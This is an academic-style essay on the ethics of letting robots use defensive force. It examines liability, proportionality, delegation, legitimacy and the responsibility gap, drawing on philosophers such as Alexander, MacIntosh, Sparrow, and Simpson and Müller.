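# Letting robots use defensive force: can transparency and public approval make it legitimate?

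## Defensive force, delegation and legitimacy: the terms of the question

In the research literature, "robot self-defence" means a robot using force to protect a person from an attacker. Robots that can use force on people already exist, mostly in the police and military. Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023), in *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*, describe a robot with a stun gun, tested at a Chinese airport, and a remotely operated machine that US police used to kill a gunman in 2016. They knew of no robot in everyday surroundings that could step in to defend someone. Whether anyone should build one is partly an engineering question, but mostly a moral and political one. The moral and political question is whether people may authorise a machine to decide on force by itself, and whether open rules, attention to circumstances and public approval would make that arrangement legitimate. Any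 answer has to distinguish force that people accept from force that is justified, because people can accept unjustified force or reject justified force.

Suppose a cleaning robot is working late at night in the lobby of an apartment building when a man with a knife seizes a resident. The robot's alarm is sounding and the police are on their way, but she cannot pull free. The robot could do nothing more, block the man with its body, push him away from her, or hit him hard enough to injure him.

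### When defensive force is justified

Injuring people is ordinarily wrong, so even a push needs a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) sets out the usual one, which begins with an unjust threat, meaning a threat of harm to someone who is not liable to it. People become liable when, through their own conduct, they lose the right not to be harmed in a given defence. The man with the knife has lost that right, at least for some amount of harm, while the resident has kept hers. He would therefore have no right to fight back against the push, or to complain or claim compensation afterwards.

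Philosophers disagree about which conduct makes a person lose this right, and the disagreement matters when the man is not plainly to blame. Suppose he is delusional and believes the resident is about to kill him. On Kimberly Ferzan's account, only blameworthy attackers are liable to defensive force, and he is not blameworthy. Jeff McMahan and Michael Otsuka require only that the attacker be morally responsible for the threat, which on Otsuka's version takes a sound mind, control over one's actions and awareness of the danger. He fails that test too. Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that he is liable because he will violate the resident's right unless someone stops him. Mild force can be permissible whichever account is right, because force against a person who keeps all his rights can be the lesser evil if the good at stake greatly exceeds the harm, and saving a life greatly outweighs causing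 some bruises. This argument does not justify killing him, because that would take one life to save one.

Proportionality requires that the harm done not be excessive relative to the harm averted. If the man were only about to slap the resident, fracturing his skull would be disproportionate even if nothing else would stop him. Proportionality also depends on whom the force harms. The man is liable to defensive harm, and intuitively a defender may do him more harm than he threatens. Philosophers assess harm to him under narrow proportionality. A neighbour who steps out of the lift into the robot's path is not liable to any harm. Harming her falls under wide proportionality, and only a far larger good could justify it.

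Necessity, the condition that no less harmful means would avert the threat, is harder to program than it looks. A robot could list its options from mild to severe and take the mildest that works, but each option has only some chance of working. If killing an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 10 per cent chance, killing probably counts as necessary. If breaking his arm has a 70 per cent chance, perhaps it doesn't. The robot therefore needs an estimate of how likely blocking is to succeed against this man, and somebody has to decide how much extra risk the resident should run to spare the attacker an injury. Necessity also covers only the means a defender has, so earlier choices matter. A man who destroys his Taser and then has to shoot has a poor claim that shooting was necessary. An owner who saves money by buying a strong robot with no alarm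 seems to be in a milder version of the same position.

American law also requires that the harm be imminent, meaning that it is happening or about to happen. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) reduces US self-defence law to two principles: a reasonable belief of imminent physical harm, and a proportional response. The robot may not push the man because he showed a knife yesterday, or after he has dropped it and headed for the door. Scholars have debated how well imminence indicates necessity, but courts have continued to require it. Because the test is reasonable belief, a human defender who reasonably took the knife for a real one may still have a legal defence if the man and the resident turn out to be actors rehearsing a scene. Philosophers similarly distinguish what is permissible given the facts from what is permissible given the defender's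 evidence, and most of their work on defence concerns the facts.

The robot in the lobby is defending somebody else. In Thomson's view this need not matter, because if the man has lost his right not to be pushed, anyone well placed may push him. Other philosophers hold that certain justifications belong only to the victim and the people close to her, so she might be permitted to kill an innocent person who endangers her when a stranger would not be. A cleaning robot seems closer to a stranger, so it might lack these justifications.

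The victim's wishes also matter. Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, imagines a man in a lift while an attacker saws through the cable. A passer-by could shoot the attacker, but the man refuses because he is deeply committed to non-violence, and many people think the passer-by must then not shoot. Parry requires only the absence of a valid refusal, not actual consent, since otherwise nobody could defend a person who is asleep. In the lobby, the resident's silence therefore leaves the robot free to act. If she shouts "leave him alone", it matters whether she is refusing freely or because the man is her husband and she fears what he will do later, a possibility that Cooney and colleagues raise for domestic violence.

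### What counts as robot self-defence

Cooney and colleagues define robot self-defence as a robot's use of force to protect a person in its care from an attacker who poses an immediate physical danger, when safe retreat is not possible. The requirement of immediate danger corresponds to imminence, and the retreat condition covers part of necessity. The definition omits liability and proportionality, so an act can meet it without being justified. For example, a robot that fractured a man's skull to prevent a slap would arguably meet the definition.

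They set further conditions for when such force could be permissible. The robot must detect an attack, under way or imminent, that only force will stop. Intervening must be likely to do less harm than holding back, and the robot must have enough confidence in its own perception and abilities. The comparison of harms fits poorly with the philosophers' account. If three men set about breaking the resident's arm, stopping them may require breaking an arm of each attacker. The usual view permits that because all three are liable, but a robot that simply minimised injuries would not intervene.

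The definition excludes a robot that protects only itself. Cooney and colleagues reason that owners can repair or replace a robot, and that danger to people is more important. The law also supports this exclusion. Zhu and colleagues note that a robot is property with no right of self-preservation, so a frightened person may be justified in destroying one over a fairly minor threat. They describe each case of defence by its threat, protector and protectee. A person fending off a robot is (robot, human, self), and the lobby case would be (human, robot, other). If the man kicks the robot aside to get at the resident, a robot that braces itself or shoves back is protecting her by protecting itself. This still falls within the definition.

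The example uses a cleaning robot because Cooney and colleagues have in mind machines whose main job isn't defence and which might defend someone only once or twice while in service. They also treat obstruction as less than force. In the story that closes their paper, set in 2044, the law bars a self-driving car from using force, so it can only get in the attacker's way, sound an alarm and flood the area with red light. On this view, blocking the man in the lobby is the last option before force, though running into a heavy machine at speed may well injure him.

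### Who decides on the force

A security guard across town might drive the lobby robot by remote control and use it to push the man. The force is then remotely operated. If she instead watches on a screen while the machine decides, and can press a button to stop it, the force is supervised. Force is autonomous when the machine selects the target and applies force without a human decision about that particular use. This includes supervised force as well as force that nobody is watching, because in both cases the machine makes the choice.

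The US Department of Defense draws the line in the same place. Its 2023 definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input, including weapons that an operator can override (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that these categories depend on the human's role in choosing and engaging targets, not on the machine's sophistication. Elsewhere the term has no settled meaning, and people routinely conflate the categories, a complaint made in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The American definition may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

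A stop button's usefulness depends on how much time there is to press it. Cooney and colleagues point out that people who have not been concentrating are slow to take over suddenly from a partly automated machine, and a stabbing takes seconds. Who controls the robot can also change during an incident. In their story, the building's humanoid custodian decides on its own that it must intervene and pushes the attacker back. The police then take control of the robot and speak through it while it still holds him.

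The phrase "the robot decides" also blurs the difference between choosing a rule in advance and choosing a target on the spot. Suppose that in March the residents' association adopts a rule that the robot may block or push, but never strike, anyone who attacks a person in the lobby. One night in November, the robot determines that the rule applies to a particular man, without any person having chosen him as a target. Delegation is the association's act in March of authorising the robot to decide on force within set limits.

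Military systems have the same structure. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon, in which sensors detect features such as heat, shape or speed, and software compares them with a target profile that people have set beforehand. The article also describes an offensive use, a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Operators apparently sent the drone towards a petrol station, where its software picked the specific target, probably the propane tanks.

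How much people have decided in March depends on how the rule is worded. "Push anyone who holds a blade within a metre of another person" leaves the robot little to judge, but it will eventually make the robot push over a man carrying a cake knife to a birthday party. "Use reasonable force against attackers" avoids this mistake if the robot's judgement is good, but the association has then left nearly the whole decision to the robot.

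### Acceptance, permission and authority

Legitimacy has a descriptive and a normative sense. In the descriptive sense, which comes from the sociologist Max Weber, a practice is legitimate when people accept it as rightful, and a survey can find out whether they do. In the normative sense, legitimacy is an authority's moral right to decide and enforce, whether or not people accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) notes that philosophers disagree about whether normative legitimacy is justified coercion or a right to rule. Nearly all the residents might approve of a robot that keeps shoving delivery riders by mistake. Their approval would make the robot legitimate in Weber's sense, but it would not weaken the riders' complaint.

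Permissible force is different from legitimate authority to use force. A passer-by who drags the man off the resident acts permissibly but has no authority over anyone. A police force with every right to enforce the law can still hit someone it should not have hit. Even if the lobby robot pushed the right man, and only as hard as necessary, people could still ask what entitled the association to station it there.

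Anyone may defend a person under attack, so the association arguably needed no entitlement to arrange a single rescue. That argument is weaker for a standing rule, made by people who will not be present, that a machine enforces against everyone who walks through the door, including visitors. Such an arrangement begins to look like a small form of government. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* applies the term to governing organisations of all sizes, from states and international agencies to municipalities. A residents' association whose robot is allowed to push people is perhaps a smaller example.

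### The three-part claim

The claim to test is that delegated defensive force is legitimate if it is transparent, context-sensitive and endorsed. This is close to trivial if "legitimate" is descriptive and means that people accept the force, because endorsement already amounts to acceptance. The normative claim is strong because it treats the three conditions as jointly sufficient, so one convincing case of illegitimate force that meets all three would refute it. Someone might fall back on the weaker claim that the conditions are necessary, or that they merely help, but evidence for either would not show that they are sufficient.

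Transparency covers several practices that benefit different people. Notice before the robot uses force, such as a sign at the entrance or a spoken warning, mainly helps the man with the knife, who can still stop. Cooney and colleagues suggest that a robot capable of force should perhaps not look weaker than it is, in which case its appearance would also give notice. After each use of force, a report can explain the reasons for it, covering how severe the attack was, how immediate the threat was and whether the man resisted. He or the resident can then use the report to contest what the robot did. Public rules and records let people who were not there judge the practice as a whole. Zhu and colleagues propose a modest rule of this kind, urging companies to advertise that a person's physical safety always comes before the robot's. Publishing the rules also creates a risk, since someone who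 knows what triggers the robot can stage an attack to set it off.

Context sensitivity is the ability to adjust the response to the facts that determine whether force is justified, some of which are small. In *Rowe v. United States*, which Zhu and colleagues discuss, Rowe kicked a man, who then came at him with a knife. Because Rowe had stepped back after the kick, he regained the right to defend himself. If the resident in the lobby had kicked first, whether she counted as a victim might depend on one step back she took before the robot's camera was pointing at her. A rule short enough to post at the entrance is unlikely to cover such a detail.

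Endorsement can mean favourable public opinion, which surveys like the one by Cooney and colleagues in Japan and the United States measure. It can also mean individual consent, perhaps through a clause in the resident's lease, or a democratic decision by the association or a city council. These three can conflict. In a case from the philosophical literature, a father is beating his five adult children. Four competently refuse a neighbour's help and one asks for it. Many people think the neighbour may step in, because a majority cannot waive one person's protection. Endorsement is weakest for a visitor whom the robot mistakes for an attacker. He has no vote in the building and signed no lease. He did walk past the sign at the entrance, but he may only have been delivering a parcel.

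## Arguments that a person's defence may be handed to a machine

### Defence by proxy

If a neighbour had been in the lobby, he could have pushed the man with the knife away from the resident. The simplest argument for the robot extends his permission to whatever he uses:

1. Anyone may use necessary and proportionate force against a liable attacker to protect the victim.
2. Anyone who may do this in person may also do it through a guard, a dog or a device.
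3. The robot is such a device, so the residents' association may use it to protect people.

Few philosophers would dispute that the neighbour may defend the victim. Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, grounds this permission in fairness. If an attacker's wrongdoing means that someone must suffer harm, it is fair for the attacker to suffer it instead of the victim, as long as the harm is proportionate, and a third party may bring this about.

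Extending the argument from the neighbour to his proxy is harder, because a broom, a guard and a dog stand in for him in different ways. If he picks up a broom, he still chooses whom to hit. A guard chooses for himself, but he is a person who could have defended the resident without anyone's permission, including the association's. A dog also chooses its target, but it has no permission of its own, and people judge its owner by how he trained it and where he let it loose. The robot is most like the dog, except that it follows a rule that people wrote.

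MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, thinks such differences matter little. Commanders send soldiers into battle and police chiefs send officers on patrol without directly controlling what they do, and law and morality already regulate these arrangements. He makes an exception for the limits of the technology at a given time, and those limits are most of the problem in the lobby.

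When the association adopts its rule in March, nobody is attacking anyone, so it has no permission to push any particular person, only a conditional permission to push whoever turns out to be liable. The robot's push on the man with the knife meets that condition, but the association had no permission to hand over for a push on a delivery rider, who is not liable. The proxy argument therefore justifies the robot's correct uses of force, but it doesn't settle how much risk of mistaken force the association may impose on everyone who comes through the door.

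Restricting where the machine works is one way to reduce that risk. The philosopher Susanne Burri, quoted in Arandjelović's *A Case for 'Killer Robots'*, argues that a robot need not be a sophisticated moral thinker if a conscientious commander deploys it only where it can identify conditions sufficient for permissible harm. One such place might be the airspace over an aircraft carrier, an example from MacIntosh's *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law* (2014). Nothing has a legitimate reason to be there, so a gun could fire at anything large, fast and close that isn't carrying a civilian transponder.

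A lobby is nearly the opposite, because almost everyone in it has a good reason to be there, and two brothers wrestling can look a lot like an attack. A locked jewellery shop at night would be an easier setting, but there is usually nobody there to defend. Arandjelović considers Burri's restriction unnecessary, because human moral judgement is inconsistent and critics demand more of machines than of people. He may be right that machines should not be held to a higher standard than people, but a robot would still have to meet the human standard.

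### Devices set in advance

The proxy argument allows the robot only as much force as the neighbour could use. Alexander (1980), in *The Doomsday Machine*, argues that an automatic device may do far more harm. Writing about punishment, he imagines a satellite that everyone knows about and nobody can stop. It detects every crime and the criminal's state of mind, and it disintegrates anyone who knowingly commits a crime without an excuse, including people who deliberately overstay in a parking space.

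Since this sounds monstrous, Alexander works up to it through milder cases. In one, a burglar telephones a homeowner, says he has a bad heart and might die searching the house, and asks him to leave the valuables in plain sight. The owner hides them on the top shelf of his closet and comes home to find the burglar dead on the floor. In another, a would-be intruder writes to a castle owner that he cannot swim, and that his death will be the owner's fault unless the owner drains the moat. Alexander expects most readers to agree that neither owner has to comply.

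He then looks for a morally important difference between the moat and the satellite. Certainty is not one, since people he asked informally saw no difference if the satellite missed two crimes in three. Nor is timing, because a snake guarding the castle might have venom that takes a year to kill. The device need not even save the property. A diamond could contain a bomb, with a notice warning thieves about it, and the explosion would destroy the diamond too. His argument comes to this:

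1. An owner may leave a deadly obstacle in the path of a wrongdoer who knows about it and has no right to go on.
2. A device that harms only warned and knowing wrongdoers is morally no different from such an obstacle.
3. The harm it does therefore need not be proportionate to the wrong.

Alexander argues that the force need not be necessary either. In his example, five hundred sunbathers trespass on a courthouse lawn, and the sheriff could have deputies carry them off. Alexander holds that the sheriff is permitted instead to put a machine gun on the roof, announce that it will start spraying the lawn with bullets in five minutes, and leave.

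The sheriff's case is hard to accept, but the moat example shows why the proportionality requirement might be less strict when someone sets a device in advance. A person pointing a gun at a thief must decide at that moment whether to kill him to save some jewels. The castle's owner made his choice before there was a thief, and the thief made the last choice and could have walked away. Alexander, who describes the thief as taking a gamble, thinks that if competent adults may gamble away their money, they may also gamble away their protection against excessive harm, provided the gamble is fair.

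Nino (1986) explains the difference in terms of causation. On a well-known legal test, the cause of a result is the voluntary act closest to it. When a device kills a thief, that act is the thief's, so he causes his own death, whereas someone who wounds an attacker with a knife causes the wound himself. This test seems too broad when applied to the robot. If the robot shoves a delivery rider who walks in, the rider's entry is the last voluntary act, so the test implausibly implies that he caused the shove. The test avoids this result if an act counts as voluntary only when the person knows what it will set off, but then the warning matters more than the order of events.

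Quinn (1985), in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish*, argues that people may threaten wrongdoers with certain harms to protect themselves, and that carrying out such a threat is morally equivalent to making it. According to Cogley, Quinn links the two by imagining "auto-retaliators" that mechanically identify and punish lawbreakers, and argues that if people may set these up, they may also set up a system in which humans do the punishing.

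Quinn's position is narrower than Alexander's because he makes the right to threaten depend on the right of self-defence. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, thinks it is still too permissive, since a woman may kill a man to stop him raping her, but death is too severe a punishment for rape. Quinn also objected to punishing someone solely to deter others, since that uses him as a means. Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, disputes this objection. If Quinn is right, the association may not have its robot use extra force on one attacker just to deter others.

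Both philosophers argue from what a machine may do to what people may do by hand, and critics have mostly attacked that step. Finkelstein objects that a device requires only one choice, made beforehand, which its preventive purpose could justify. A person who carries out a threat has to choose again after it has failed to prevent anything, and that second choice is the one that needs justifying. Cogley allows that a gardener might build a shark-filled moat around his roses but denies that he may push a rose thief into it. These objections don't apply to the robot, because it already is the device. If anything, they suggest that a machine could have more latitude than a guard.

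Whether a machine may use more force than a person depends partly on whether someone can stop it. Alexander asks whether an owner who comes home to find crocodiles attacking a trespasser in his moat must call them off if he can do so with a whistle. Alexander does not settle this, but observes that if the answer is yes, people have a strong incentive to build machines that nobody can call off. The answer is surely yes if the trespasser came only to take roses. A guard supervising the lobby robot can also stop the attack, so proportionality binds her, and the robot has no extra latitude unless the association takes away her stop button. It would be strange if removing that safeguard made more violence permissible, since the man who destroyed his Taser and then had to shoot was no more justified for having destroyed it.

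Cogley also notes, as Quinn admitted, that people who deploy an auto-retaliator foresee the harm it does but do not intend it. This is believable for a moat, which can keep thieves out without drowning anyone, but less believable for a robot that stops attackers by hitting them. In March, the association would already intend the robot to hit whoever attacked.

Alexander also assumes a good deal about whom his devices harm. He stipulates that they are no danger to anyone who acts in ignorance, by mistake or with an excuse, and the satellite spares people who act in the heat of passion or are too young or too disturbed to be responsible. It is unclear how many of the people who attack someone in a lobby would fall outside these exceptions. The sign at the entrance does little to warn a man who is too angry to read it, and Alexander leaves open how well a wrongdoer must understand the odds for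 the gamble to be fair.

Even if the robot could pick out only attackers who were fully responsible and had read the sign, Alan Goldman, whom Alexander quotes, would still deny that the warning justifies disproportionate force. Goldman argues that a man who threatens to assault anyone who says something he believes to be false gains no right to do so, and neither does a society that threatens to cut off thieves' hands. Alexander replies that the assault fails his requirement of a wrongful act, because people are entitled to speak, and that the rest of Goldman's case is mere assertion. But stealing is wrongful, so cutting off thieves' hands after fair warning meets all of Alexander's requirements, and most people would still condemn it.

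Farrell, in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, similarly finds it far from obvious how warning someone bears on whether harming her is justified. Finkelstein worries that people could justify nearly any harm by threatening it first. Her example is the courthouse machine gun, whose use Alexander accepts. Anyone who does not accept it should conclude that notice and a wrongful act are not enough to justify lethal force.

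The argument may still support a weaker claim, that a warned wrongdoer has to put up with somewhat more harm than an unwarned one. Few people object to spikes at the exit of a car park, even though the spikes can do more damage than the wrong they prevent. But this makes little difference in the lobby case. A necessary and proportionate push is justified without a sign, and Finkelstein points out that nobody has to give notice before defending herself against an imminent attack. The argument from devices becomes important only when someone wants the robot to exceed ordinary defensive force, and it is least convincing there.

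### A robot has no life to lose

A human guard who steps between a knife and its target may be killed. Bradley Strawser argues in *Moral Predators* (2010), a defence of remotely operated military aircraft, that people who send others to do something worthwhile should not expose them to lethal risks the task does not require. On that principle, the association should not send the guard if a robot would do as well. Cooney and colleagues add that people who go to a victim's aid risk injury or arrest. They also suggest that even a robot unable to fight might make people feel safer by giving an attacker another possible target.

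This is a good argument for sending a machine, but it doesn't settle who should control it. A guard who steers the robot remotely is as safe as one who lets it act alone. Strawser's principle therefore supports autonomous force only if remote control would be too slow or too unreliable. That may be true during a stabbing, but it probably isn't when a drunk has been shouting at the concierge for ten minutes.

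Because a robot has no life to lose, it also has less justification for using force than a guard does. Suppose stepping between the man and the resident would work nine times in ten, but a guard who did it would have a one-in-five chance of being stabbed. The guard might reasonably hit the man with a baton from a distance instead. A robot facing the same odds would risk only repairable damage. It could let the man stab its arm, hold on to him and wait for the police, so it would not need to use the baton.

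MacIntosh grants part of this. Because a robot has no interests of its own, he says, people can ask it to respond more gently and thoughtfully than a vulnerable human. If one side in a fight can do no damage, it might as well be allowed to flail away. But military robots, he adds, will be very expensive, and losing one may lead to deaths later, so there may be nearly as much at stake in a machine's survival as in a soldier's. However well that argument works for an army, it does little to justify a cleaning robot defending itself. The robot may protect itself while the resident still needs it, but once she has got away, it can let the man kick it.

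Lethal force is harder to rule out. A robot must never kill to save itself, since that would exchange a life for property. But when the resident's life is in danger, killing the attacker could be the only way to save her in time, and her life counts for as much as it would if a human guard were protecting her. Killing would be necessary less often for a robot than for a guard, because a machine that can withstand a knife has more ways to stop the attacker, and its makers had years to give it others, such as a padded arm that pins him to the wall.

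Because a robot cannot plead self-defence, MacIntosh considers putting a man inside it who would be just vulnerable enough to need its autonomous weapons for his own safety. MacIntosh argues that this is not a cheat, since the operation's purpose is to let people like this man walk safely through the area. But the plan exposes someone to danger partly to justify more force, and Strawser's principle counts strongly against that. Putting the man there is also unnecessary, since MacIntosh insists that defending other people can justify violence too.

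### Enforcing a rule without second thoughts

MacIntosh thinks the rule of law can require automation, not just permit it. Its purpose, he argues, is for people to live under principles applied impartially, but human enforcers are biased, weak-willed and easily tired. He hopes machines can avoid these failings, as does the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. The machines' designers can work without the pressure of a real emergency, have others check the result for bias and consult groups with different perspectives. MacIntosh concludes that anyone who values the rule of law should automate its enforcement as far as possible.

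He argues that a robot doing a police officer's job would need only the skills of that job, and would not have to be a complete moral agent. Police officers don't make laws or pass sentence, so the robot wouldn't need to either. It could make mistakes, provided it did at least as well as people do.

The argument works best on what MacIntosh calls the rote conception of law, where enforcement means applying unambiguous rules literally. On the rival deliberation conception, people argue about what ambiguous rules mean and whether they fit the case. MacIntosh concedes that, on this view, machines short of full human reasoning could take over only some tasks, such as parking enforcement. Self-defence seems to fit the deliberation conception much better, since a single step back, as in Rowe's case, can decide who has a right to it.

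MacIntosh also thought, in 2016, that perceptual skills were the hardest to automate. A program could easily diagnose an illness from a list of symptoms, but would struggle to see that a patient was in pain. Most of the lobby robot's work is recognising that someone is in trouble, and the rule it then applies is short. If he was right, defending people is one of the worse parts of the law to automate first.

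MacIntosh's separate argument against last-minute reconsideration is more interesting for defence. He describes situations in which it would be a mistake to have a human being decide just before a weapon does its harm, as many critics want. Someone who plans calmly may see more clearly than she will in the confusion of a fight. If she knew beforehand that pity would tempt her to call off the weapon, and allowed for it, then feeling pity later gives her no new reason to stop. A radio link that lets her recall the weapon might also let an enemy take it over. Sometimes the killing would traumatise or coarsen whoever had to carry it out. And some weapons, such as bullets, cannot be stopped just before they do harm.

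MacIntosh agrees, however, that new facts can give the planner grounds to reconsider, such as learning that many more people will die than she expected. This exception matters more in a lobby than on a battlefield, because MacIntosh's planner is best informed when she activates the weapon, while a defender is best informed during the attack. In March, the association can sensibly decide that insults are no reason to push harder, which an angry guard might forget in November. But it cannot know in advance whether the man will drop his knife, which could end the threat, and with it the justification for force, in a second.

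MacIntosh would let the robot itself reconsider, because he cares less about who or what makes a decision than about whether the decision is right. So even if he is correct about human vetoes, his argument does not support using a robot that cannot stop itself. He criticises landmines on similar grounds, because armies lay them with no plan to turn them off when the war ends. The association's rule presumably needs an end date for the same reason.

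### Rescue and the trolley problem

Cooney and colleagues suggest that if robots come to have abilities like ours, they might acquire duties, rights and protections similar to those of human bystanders. They open with Kitty Genovese, whom a man stabbed to death in 1964 while neighbours ignored or misunderstood her cries. They point out that some places impose a duty to rescue, and that some laws protect Good Samaritans who step in. The argument would be that people should rescue a victim when they would sacrifice little by doing so, and a capable robot would sacrifice almost nothing, so it should intervene.

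A cleaning robot cannot have duties, so a duty to rescue would have to fall on its owner. The duty would be strong where the help is harmless. It would be hard to excuse an owner who, to save electricity, had switched off the robot's ability to call the police, sound an alarm or open a door for the resident. Using a robot to hit an attacker makes rescue easier and safer for the rescuer, but it does not reduce the harm to the attacker, or to a person the robot mistakes for one. Force against the attacker must be justified by his liability, not by the duty to rescue, although that duty may make it obligatory to use force that is already permitted.

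Cooney and colleagues also compare the robot's choice with the trolley problem, in which a vehicle will hit five people unless it swerves and hits one. In their version, the five are somewhere they should not be and the one is where he should be. They find three differences:

- The attacker is plainly in the wrong, so a moral rule against sacrificing the innocent does not protect him as it protects the one person beside the road. The consequences are less clear. Everyone knows that a vehicle can kill, whereas the robot might injure the attacker worse than he would have injured the victim, or might fail to stop him.
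- Doing nothing in the trolley case spares the person who followed the rules. In the lobby, doing nothing abandons her.
- Vehicles are everywhere, but drivers almost never have to choose whom to kill. Robots that defend people do not yet exist in everyday life, but violence is common. In one study they cite, about 80 per cent of children aged 7 to 15 had witnessed a fight.

The frequency of fights makes the problem worth studying, but it is a poor guide to how often only force would save someone, because most playground fights end without a robot stepping in. The contrasts about wrongdoing and inaction matter more morally, and they hold as long as the robot has identified the attacker correctly. If it has the wrong man, it injures someone who was doing nothing wrong and saves nobody, so doing nothing would have been better. The robot has to work out who is attacking whom from a struggle,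 whereas a person at the trolley's lever can see who is standing where. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, as many philosophers believe, uncertainty about who is attacking should count more against hitting than against waiting.

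## Objections from responsibility, respect and moral reasons

Even if the lobby robot pushes the right man, and only as hard as necessary, some philosophers would object because a machine made the choice. Many worries about armed machines, such as misuse by governments, depend on how people use them. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, separates these worries from the stronger claim, which he disputes, that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. Those who make the stronger claim say that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what the machine does, that it cannot respect the people it harms, or that it cannot act for moral reasons. Nearly all of them were thinking of killing in war, so their arguments may not apply to a push.

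### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that nothing has malfunctioned. The machine has full knowledge of the situation and reasons for what it does, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow considers whom they could charge instead:

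- The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience will eventually make choices that its makers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commander took a risk by sending the weapon, much as an officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this is the right view of existing weapons. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders no longer determine what it does, and it is unfair to punish her for its choices.
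- Holding the machine responsible would mean punishing it, and punishment requires suffering. It would have to be suffering that people would regret having caused if the machine proved innocent. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the bombing, and he holds that fighting justly requires someone who can be. He argues that accepting responsibility for killing an enemy is the least respect that the enemy's life demands, and that the relatives are entitled to know who killed him and why. A practical reason is that courts cannot try war crimes without identifying the criminals. On his view, a weapon is unethical if its nature typically prevents people from holding anyone responsible, which is part of his objection to anti-personnel mines.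 An occasional accident for which nobody is responsible does not make a weapon unethical.

When no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm because a machine chose it, philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible themselves. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls his argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and explores robots built to respond to blame. Such robots might behave better, but they would not satisfy Sparrow unless they could also suffer.

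Requiring a human operator to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. Sparrow expects armies to drop the requirement, because combat is getting faster and enemies can jam radio links. He adds that a pilot who fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile is already relying on a decision he did not make.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, accept that responsibility gaps exist. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But Simpson and Müller deny that child soldiers leave a similar gap. Joseph Kony and his lieutenants in the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children, are responsible for the killings those children committed. Someone who gives a learner the car keys and stays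 at home is likewise responsible if the learner crashes. In each case an adult gave a dangerous task to someone not fully competent to do it, and Simpson and Müller think that anyone who deploys a nearly autonomous robot does the same.

This seems right when the people deploying the machine know that it isn't fully competent. It is less clear when a machine passed every reasonable test and then hurt someone anyway. For these cases, Simpson and Müller borrow an idea from engineering. A bridge's tolerance level, their term for how reliable it must be, depends on what it costs, what it is worth and who would be hurt if it fell. The builder is to blame if the bridge falls because they put too much sand in the concrete, but nobody is to blame if a properly built bridge falls because of rain of a kind expected once in 300 years.

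Military robots could kill some civilians without anyone being blameworthy, and Simpson and Müller think deploying them could still be permissible. People can owe something without being to blame. For example, a company that sells a valuable malaria drug may owe compensation to the few patients who hallucinate because of it, even though the company was right to sell it.

Their argument therefore turns on who bears the risk of mistakes. The robots must put enemy civilians at less risk than a human army would, and the remaining risk must be as low as technology allows. A lower total number of deaths is not enough, as they show with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and a government can choose among several policies:

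| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die so that the rest can be safer. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off than before. Simpson and Müller would prefer to spread G's ten deaths evenly, but that isn't possible with robots in war, which protect one side's soldiers completely and, at best, make the other side's civilians somewhat safer. This distribution of risk resembles G, and Simpson and Müller think the civilians could reasonably agree to it.

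The argument here depends on what the civilians' risk is compared with. Sparrow (2016) discusses a similar appeal to civilians' preferences in *Robots and respect*. Civilians might well choose robots over poorly trained nineteen-year-olds with guns, but the same army imposes both threats, so Sparrow thinks their consent is in many ways coerced.

In the lobby too, the robot's effect on delivery riders depends on what was there before. If it replaces a guard who shoved the wrong person twice as often, riders are safer. If the building had no guard, the robot adds a risk of being shoved by mistake, and a rider who spends two minutes a week in the lobby gains very little from protection against knife attacks there. In that case the robot resembles policy F, because riders bear a new risk mainly for the residents' benefit.

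Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose to close the responsibility gap through what they call a moral gambit. Those who design, develop or deploy the weapon would knowingly volunteer to accept responsibility in advance, even for things nobody could have predicted (Chomanski 2023, *A Moral Bind?*). The volunteers must understand the system well, and there must be audits and a way to put mistakes right. Because the commander would have agreed to accept responsibility, this partly answers Sparrow's complaint that punishing her is unfair.

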